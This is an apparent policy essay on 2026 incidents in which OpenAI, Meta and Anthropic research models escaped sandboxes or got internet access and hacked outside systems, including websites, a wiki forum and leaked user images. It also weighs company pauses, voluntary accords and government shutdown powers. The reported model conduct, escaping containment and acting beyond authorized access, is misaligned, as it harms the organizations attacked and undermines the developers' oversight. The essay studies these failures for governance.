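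OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out staff time and any lead OpenAI lost to competitors. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

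OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its products, and work on new ones continued. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale although it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could reasonably defend this, since the commercial version has safeguards that the company had switched off for the test. With the model still on sale, OpenAI lost research time and computing power in the first pause but no existing sales.

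OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. The alert on 19 July was about agents that had taken control of one of its own research clusters, so, like Colonial, the company was partly protecting itself. It also had its employees to consider. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

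Still, the pause was a real sacrifice for OpenAI because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing closely with Anthropic, which was not pausing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

### A promise to halt

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and halted some internal work with the model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

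The company had already promised in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy published on its website, to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

Some experts thought the models in the July attack had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. That month, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnson, the founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy covered the models, but he saw room for dispute because the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws they exploited might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

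With Astra, OpenAI carried out at least part of its promise. It kept many Astra training runs and tests on hold until it could move them to safer environments, though it let others continue under its strictest controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given to any model, and said the model required stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), only 27 days after the first public warning.

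Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the policy. Some development went on throughout August, but the policy allowed work to continue once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided what was adequate. The company was also rewriting the policy that month, on the grounds that most of it dated from 2023 and treated as theoretical some dangers that had since become real. That was a sensible reason for an update, but rewriting the policy then also meant that OpenAI could change its promise just as keeping it became a burden.

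### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of its sandbox and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

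OpenAI had become better at detecting breaches. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. But it was still slow to act. In August it had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert was one of these, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. Colonial's staff, by comparison, had stopped an entire pipeline within an hour and a quarter of finding a ransom note.

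In September, the model was internal and company policy was to stop it, so no one had to weigh lost revenue against public safety. The delay came from a failed mechanism and the time people took to notice and correct it. If a model could copy itself or attack a hospital, two and a half hours might be far too long, even for a company that fully intended to stop it.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 25 September, five days after it happened, and announced a second pause, this time of all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would never resume training the model responsible, and would resume training the others only after confirming the repair and doing more tests (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

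OpenAI judged for itself when it was ready to resume training and internal use of its most advanced models, and did so on 1 October, just 11 days after the breach. It did not announce this until 23 October. By then it had barred internet access during frontier training, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which had earlier investigated the July attack independently, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

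### The incidents nobody had reported

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records and found many earlier incidents. Kahn reported that the company had acknowledged dozens more cases in which agents took unauthorized actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

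The company deserves some credit for looking and for telling the victims. But many of them must have learned of an intrusion weeks or months after it happened, when it was too late to protect themselves. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks after learning that an agent had taken over a German wiki forum. OpenAI's explanation was that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behavior.

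Outsiders may also find what a company misses. The AI research group Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this by the time his article appeared.

### Holding back a product

OpenAI came closest to giving up sales when it decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had raised security concerns. It is unclear how much the breach of 20 September influenced the decision.

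*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, which means OpenAI had gone almost eleven weeks without releasing a new Astra model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the new model as better than its predecessors at demanding tasks while using less computing. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some revenue, since customers could have had some improvements sooner. But the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and delaying an upgrade is much easier than withdrawing a model that businesses have already built into their work.

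### Meta and Anthropic

Other developers' models also broke into real systems during tests in 2026. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system. It blamed an independent testing company, which had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems after someone accidentally gave them internet access during testing.

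ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's July attack was the only one of these incidents in which a model escaped a closed test. But all three companies had containment breaches, because their models got into other organizations' computers. Whether the model escaped a closed test affects how to fix the problem, but it matters little to the organization attacked.

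| Incident | Company's explanation | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models found unknown weaknesses in the sandbox | The research model and its relatives; reinforcement learning on upcoming models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer |
| OpenAI, September | A gap in network restrictions | The model's training, permanently; training and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October |
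| Meta, disclosed in August | A testing company's setup error | No pause reported |
| Anthropic, disclosed in summer | Accidental internet access during testing | No pause; it considered its safeguards sufficient |

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause like the one OpenAI announced four days later.

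A connection that somebody forgot to switch off would explain how the models got onto the internet, but not why they attacked other people's systems once they were there. Correcting the setup may be a proportionate response if that mistake was the only cause. The U.K. AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These results make it harder to attribute Anthropic's incident to a faulty connection alone, although they aren't a fair ranking of the two companies because the institute may have tested one model more than the other.

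### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic had once promised to pause under conditions it would define in advance. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged not to train or release models beyond certain levels of ability unless it had matching safeguards ready. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would stop until the safeguards caught up, whatever its competitors did.

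In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone and that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

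Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the plan for public reports but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A more basic objection is that no developer will stop if each waits for the others. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, because that is when a company will be most tempted to continue.

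Anthropic's position is consistent. In June 2026 it warned about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different position in August, writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

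OpenAI's experience gives some support to each side. The company paused alone for two weeks and still launched a leading model in September, so a short unilateral pause doesn't necessarily ruin a company. But Anthropic kept going while OpenAI paused, which is what Anthropic argues competitors will do. Two weeks is also far too short to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

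### Do AI companies keep their promises?

The most careful measurement so far concerns eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks with each other and the government, and protect model weights from theft.

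In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

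These scores measure only what companies disclose about their conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and security teams have good reasons to keep some details private. A company can also score well by describing a safeguard that works badly. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and its sandbox failed repeatedly in 2026. The commitments were also hard to score because several committed companies only to investing in something or working toward it. The study recommended that companies publish how they meet each promise in a form that outsiders can verify.

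None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything, but a later set came closer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, though, and decide for itself whether a model had crossed them. The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level shows how much discretion this gives companies.

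The Future of Life Institute published a newer assessment, the AI Safety Index, in December 2025. A panel of experts graded eight developers on areas such as risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of extremely powerful AI. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and the grades depend heavily on the panel's judgment. The index also covers safety work in general, so a low grade does not necessarily mean a company broke a promise.

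Outside inspection gives better evidence than either method when a company allows it. METR and Redwood Research looked at OpenAI's internal systems and in October reported flaws that scoring public documents could not have revealed.

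## What can the government ask or order an AI company to do?

Officials can ask an AI company to switch off a model, but the company can refuse without breaking the law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute gives anyone a clear power to order a shutdown. Some older emergency powers might apply to an AI developer, but Congress wrote them for other problems, and a court injunction would probably work better than any of them. Lawmakers have proposed several bills on shutting down AI systems but have passed none.

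### The accord of 29 September 2026

Nine days after OpenAI's second containment breach, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each promised four layers of controls:

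- *Internal controls* that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
- *An internal team* that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator* that assesses the same controls independently.
- *A committee of independent directors* on the company's own board, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

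The first layer should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had done that year. The promise of an outside assessment is probably the most useful. Three weeks after OpenAI restarted its training in October, outside researchers were still finding new weaknesses in its systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies could define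 the scope of their own oversight. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A more basic gap in an emergency is that the accord doesn't require anyone to warn the government. Under its four layers, a warning goes from a company's engineers to its auditors and then to its directors. None of the layers gives the government a way to request a shutdown or requires a company to answer such a request. The directors could tell managers to stop a dangerous model, but they could already do that before the accord.

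Microsoft and Amazon are also missing from the list of signatories. Both rent computing power to AI developers, so officials might need their help if a developer could not or would not stop a model.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start". The administration doesn't seem eager to go further. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it concerned terminology, making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

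### Who would make the call

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

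Trump assigned the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. These aims are usually compatible, but they would conflict if the most advanced American model had to be switched off for a month. The announcement included a promise of outreach to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, but nothing about shutdowns.

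Companies would take a call from the Force seriously, because its leader sees secret intelligence and can reach the president quickly. But CISA, the agency with the most practice at coordinating companies in a cyber emergency, has been absent from public discussion of the group. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

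The Commerce Department has a third kind of contact with developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government scientists test major new models before and after release and suggest improvements. The center's staff would know more than most officials about what a model can do and whom to call at the company. But the published descriptions of the agreements cover testing and research and include no procedure for stopping a model. In June 2026, the administration made a one-off request when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

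In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed President Macron's Paris Call, which includes a promise to build shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. It sets no deadlines, and neither the American government nor Google nor Meta signed it. The related *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) rightly states that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. An emergency requires both a working shutdown mechanism and somebody who can ask a company to use it.

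Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital chain's computer systems at two in the morning. The FBI may hear from the hospitals, CISA may be warning other hospitals, the Commerce Department's scientists may recognize the model, and the Force can wake the president. No published plan specifies which of them calls the developer. Under SOP 303, which settled that question for mobile carriers in 2006, a single federal center checks a shutdown request and passes it on.

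An AI version would also need to define "off", which might mean one customer's account, one product or every copy of the model, including those that researchers use inside the company. The developer would need someone on duty at all hours with the authority to act, and a way to confirm that the caller was genuine. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) argued for working out in advance how to detect, escalate and contain such incidents. Writing that plan would require no new law, and the six companies that signed the accord could agree to one now.

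### Testing the old powers on one case

Suppose copies of the developer's model that are working for customers have begun breaking into hospital networks. Officials want every copy stopped tonight, but the developer refuses. It thinks it can fix the behavior with an update by morning, and it doesn't want to cut off a million paying customers. The model runs in the developer's own data centers in Texas and in rented ones in Virginia and Ohio.

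The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February. The act's best-known power, which puts government contracts first, is poorly suited to shutting down an AI model, though officials could perhaps order so much computing time that the data centers had no room left to run it. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and the Commerce Department's rules for this include directives that can require a company to refrain from an action. These directives are the closest thing to a shutdown order in existing law. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War, but it did so in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

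The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would help the government's case. The developer would argue that Congress wanted to secure supplies, and that nobody needs this model's services for defense. A judge could rule for either side. The criminal penalty for disobeying is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so the government would probably have to ask a court to enforce the order. The act would be more useful if the developer were willing to stop but feared that its customers would sue, because it protects companies from damages for obeying an order. But it will lapse on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

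*Emergency economic powers.* Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block dealings in property after declaring a national emergency, and violators face up to 20 years in prison. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the property must involve some foreign interest. An American company's model that misbehaves within the United States doesn't meet either condition. The law would fit much better if Chinese hackers had stolen the model and were running it on rented American servers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges will be wary of new uses for it.

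*Communications powers.* Section 706 of the Communications Act would let the president close wire networks, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Because a data center is mainly used for computing rather than communications, officials might have to cut the cables that connect it to the outside world. The model would keep running but could no longer reach the hospitals. Other customers in the same building, possibly including hospitals, would also lose access to their systems. The government would owe the owners compensation.

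Cutting off the electricity has similar problems. The Department of Energy can use its emergency powers only when there is trouble with the grid, and large data centers have backup generators.

*Courts.* A hospital could ask a judge that night for a temporary restraining order, arguing that the developer's system was trespassing on its computers and endangering patients. A state attorney general could also ask for one. The Justice Department might need to find a statute to sue under, although in 1895 the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to get an injunction against railroad strikers without such a statute. An injunction can bind the developer's employees and anyone knowingly helping the developer, so it could cover the companies that rent data centers to the developer. If the developer disobeyed, the judge could impose a fine that grew every day.

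A court order against an AI developer could be hard to get quickly, because the developer would hold most of the evidence about what its model was doing and would send lawyers even to a hearing held by telephone. In Microsoft's botnet cases, by contrast, the company brings months of evidence against defendants who don't appear. A judge weighing a hospital's account of strange logins against an engineer's promise of a fix by morning might well put off ruling until then.

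The main federal hacking law also mostly covers people who break into computers intentionally. The developer would argue that nobody meant to attack a hospital. The same argument would make it harder for prosecutors to get a warrant to seize the servers as tools of a crime. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is testing a similar defense under California's computer crime law, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense, according to Duball. If they win, the next emergency injunction would be easier to get.

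If the president ordered the developer to stop, without relying on any statute, the company could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against the seizure of the steel mills. It might still obey, because few companies would want to explain afterwards why they fought the president in court while their software was attacking hospitals.

### How hard officials may push

Most requests come from officials who control something the company wants, such as contracts or the outcome of an investigation. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court limited how officials can use that kind of influence.

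Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged insurance companies to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA also alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's, a large insurance market, that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that, if this was true, she had violated the NRA's right to free speech. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten a company to punish or suppress somebody's views.

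To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. Under that test, an official can safely ask a company to turn off a model and show it her evidence, but telling the company it will lose its defense contracts if it refuses is much closer to coercion.

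But *Vullo* protects speech, and an official who wants to stop a model from breaking into hospital computers is not trying to silence anyone. The decision would matter more if officials disliked a chatbot's answers about an election and called them a safety problem, or if they used a safety request to punish a developer for criticizing them. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military use suggests that such punishment could happen.

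*Vullo* therefore leaves officials a good deal of room in a real emergency, but they may not know how much. A cautious government lawyer may tell a colleague not to mention consequences, and the company may then conclude that there are none. A statute authorizing orders would help, because an official could then mention a lawful order without making an improper threat.

### The shutdown proposals

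After the July attack on Hugging Face, politicians in both parties proposed ways to make sure someone could stop an AI system. They disagree mainly about who should decide.

| Proposal | Who decides | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Let the secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
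| AI Emergency Button Act | AI companies | Leave the switch in the companies' hands | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Let the government block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; under revision |
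| California's executive order | State officials | Advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works | Signed on 18 September |

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to filling the gap in the hospital case. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act without a court order or a declaration of war. The department is a logical choice because it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the secretary would be relying on an agency that has lost much of its staff.

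Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies, as Stan reported. It would help with a failure like OpenAI's in September, when staff wanted to stop a model and the automatic mechanism did not work. It would do little if a developer had a working button but didn't want to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked even this version. He has also held up the long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law.

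The broadest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, so officials would not have to depend on the developer's account of an incident. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed others. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and the draft has only one Republican backer.

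Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. A court hearing would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic has good reason to worry about. But the standard is high. In the hospital case, the government could probably prove serious harm by midnight, but the developer's lawyer would argue that harm to a few hospitals is not catastrophic.

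Governor Gavin Newsom's order in California is the only item in the table that has taken effect. It instructs state officials and doesn't by itself require companies to do anything. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and otherwise within 15 days. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each, but the law doesn't authorize the state to stop a model.

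None of the federal proposals is likely to pass soon. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report, according to Duball. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill expires and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Even with a perfect statute, shutting down a large model would be an engineering problem, as Bloomberg described in reporting cited by Stan. Large models run in data centers around the world, and the service is designed to keep running if one site fails. A company may not control all of these data centers, so a shutdown order would also have to reach the cloud providers. Shutting down copies in other countries would depend on the cooperation of the developer or a foreign government.

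### Should officials ask or order?

AI companies know their models better than officials do, and this is usually the first argument for requests over orders. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", Trump said after the September meeting. "They're very complex." After the July attack, OpenAI needed ten days to find and switch off every version of one model family, and no official would have done it faster. But an order doesn't require officials to work the controls. An order to stop every copy of a model and account for each one could leave the method to the company's engineers, as the TSA's later pipeline directives left it to pipeline companies.

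A request also seems faster than an order, since a telephone call takes a minute. But the total time depends on the company's answer, as the NSA learned when it asked for help with the 2002 Winter Olympics. An official can call a developer while a colleague drafts the order, and they can set the draft aside if the company agrees.

The argument that a power to order would discourage candor is harder to answer. Officials will often learn of a danger from the developer. If a warning can lead to a shutdown order within hours, a manager may decide to investigate for another day before telling anyone. Congress could borrow CIRCIA's protections for companies that report cyber incidents, or the electricity center's practice of keeping reports from enforcement staff. Neither quite works here, because an official would need the report that a model is out of control as evidence for an order. But there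 was little voluntary reporting in 2026, as OpenAI's late warnings to its agents' victims showed, so a power to order would put less candor at risk than the argument assumes.

Critics of the kill switch bills can also object that the government may lack people qualified to use the switch. CISA is short of people, and the Super Intelligence Force is two months old. An official who misread the evidence might turn off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and do more damage than the model would have. This is a good reason to hire people who understand AI before an emergency. It is a weaker reason to prefer requests to orders, because officials need the same judgment for both. The voluntary system does have the advantage that a company can refuse a foolish request.

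Relying on voluntary cooperation also protects AI companies from a government that wants to punish them. A president with the power to shut down any AI system might use it against a critic. In February, the administration that would hold this power tried to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on military use. Supporters of such a power sometimes take this risk too lightly. The rules for grid emergencies are a useful model, since the president must give the reason in writing and an order expires after 15 days. For AI, a limit of two or three days might be enough, with a judge reviewing the evidence before any extension.

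The best argument for government orders is that the company making the decision doesn't bear most of the harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that developers were making unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". According to Duball's summary, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. After the attack, OpenAI voluntarily stopped research models that had no customers, which defenders of cooperation can cite in reply. But no developer is yet known to have shut down its best-selling product because it was harming other people.

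Voluntary agreements also cover only the companies that join. Google and Meta signed the accord in Washington but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. A new developer might sign neither. Even among signatories, a company that stops loses customers to one that doesn't, and the accord has no penalty for the company that continues. A law would bind all of them, at least inside the United States. It would have much less effect on models whose weights anyone can download, because once thousands of people hold copies, the government has no single company to ask or order.

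It is far better to stop a dangerous model while it is still in its developer's data centers. But at that stage the evidence will be thin, so a judge will have little basis for a ruling, and the developer will probably believe it has the problem under control. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines what governments could do if an AI system had already spread beyond its developer's control. The options included shutting down much of the global internet, detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the first one. Vermeer found none of them very promising.

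For that reason, a narrow power looks better than a broad one or none. Officials would ask first, using a procedure the companies had already practiced. If a developer refused, they could order a stop that would expire after a few days unless it was upheld at a hearing. A mistaken order would cost the developer a few days' revenue, which the government could repay. The developer would also have more reason to agree to the initial request, since refusing would delay the stop by only a few hours.

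## What makes a company stop when stopping costs it money?

A company usually stops when it expects to lose more by carrying on. Colonial Pipeline's own losses were probably reason enough to stop. When most of the harm would fall on other people, a company needs another reason, such as a likely penalty or pressure from its peers. The American chemical and nuclear industries both tried to create that peer pressure, with very different results.

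### The chemical industry polices itself

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In October 1989 the main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that all its members had to adopt.

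The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers kept similar freedom in the promises they made in Seoul in 2024.

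King and Lenox, who taught at New York University's business school, tested whether the program worked. They used the toxic-release reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with what they would expect from a factory of the same size making similar products.

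Members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members sped up while members continued at about their old pace. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to be members. Some may have joined to appear more careful than they were, because outsiders couldn't easily tell careful members from careless ones.

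King and Lenox were cautious about the finding that members improved more slowly, because the difference from non-members was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with its own record over time. Few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on few cases. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

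Lenox (2004) explained part of the difficulty in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The industry seems to have accepted some of this criticism. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had modernized the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification.

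### The nuclear industry and Peach Bottom

Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors visit plants and judge how well the companies run them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which drew on well over a hundred interviews, described INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation and a powerful force for change. As the title suggests, another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so even the best operators had a reason to care how safely other companies ran their plants.

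But INPO couldn't always make a company act. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of nuclear power, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO called the problems longstanding. The company kept running the reactors for more than two years afterward.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom shut. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls, Three Mile Island Alert reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* adds that the sleeping was deliberate and that managers knew about and tolerated it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", as quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's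 *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. When INPO's staff returned that October, they complained that the company had done little to hold its senior managers accountable.

INPO had recognized the decline early, but it took a regulator to stop the reactors. King and Lenox used Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to explain why INPO had more influence than the chemical association. They also reported that INPO had twice given the NRC its findings on a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A plant manager who ignored INPO's inspectors therefore had reason to expect a visit from government inspectors.

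Two industries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Nuclear companies were far fewer than chemical companies, and regulation protected most nuclear companies from competition. A utility with an idle reactor had to buy electricity elsewhere, but its customers couldn't switch to another supplier. AI developers are also few, but their customers can switch within hours. They also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its members share safety information voluntarily, without the backing of a regulator like the NRC.

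King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of who is complying. But he and Lenox had studied gradual reductions in pollution, and a sudden shutdown may cost a company much more.

### When a self-interested company stops

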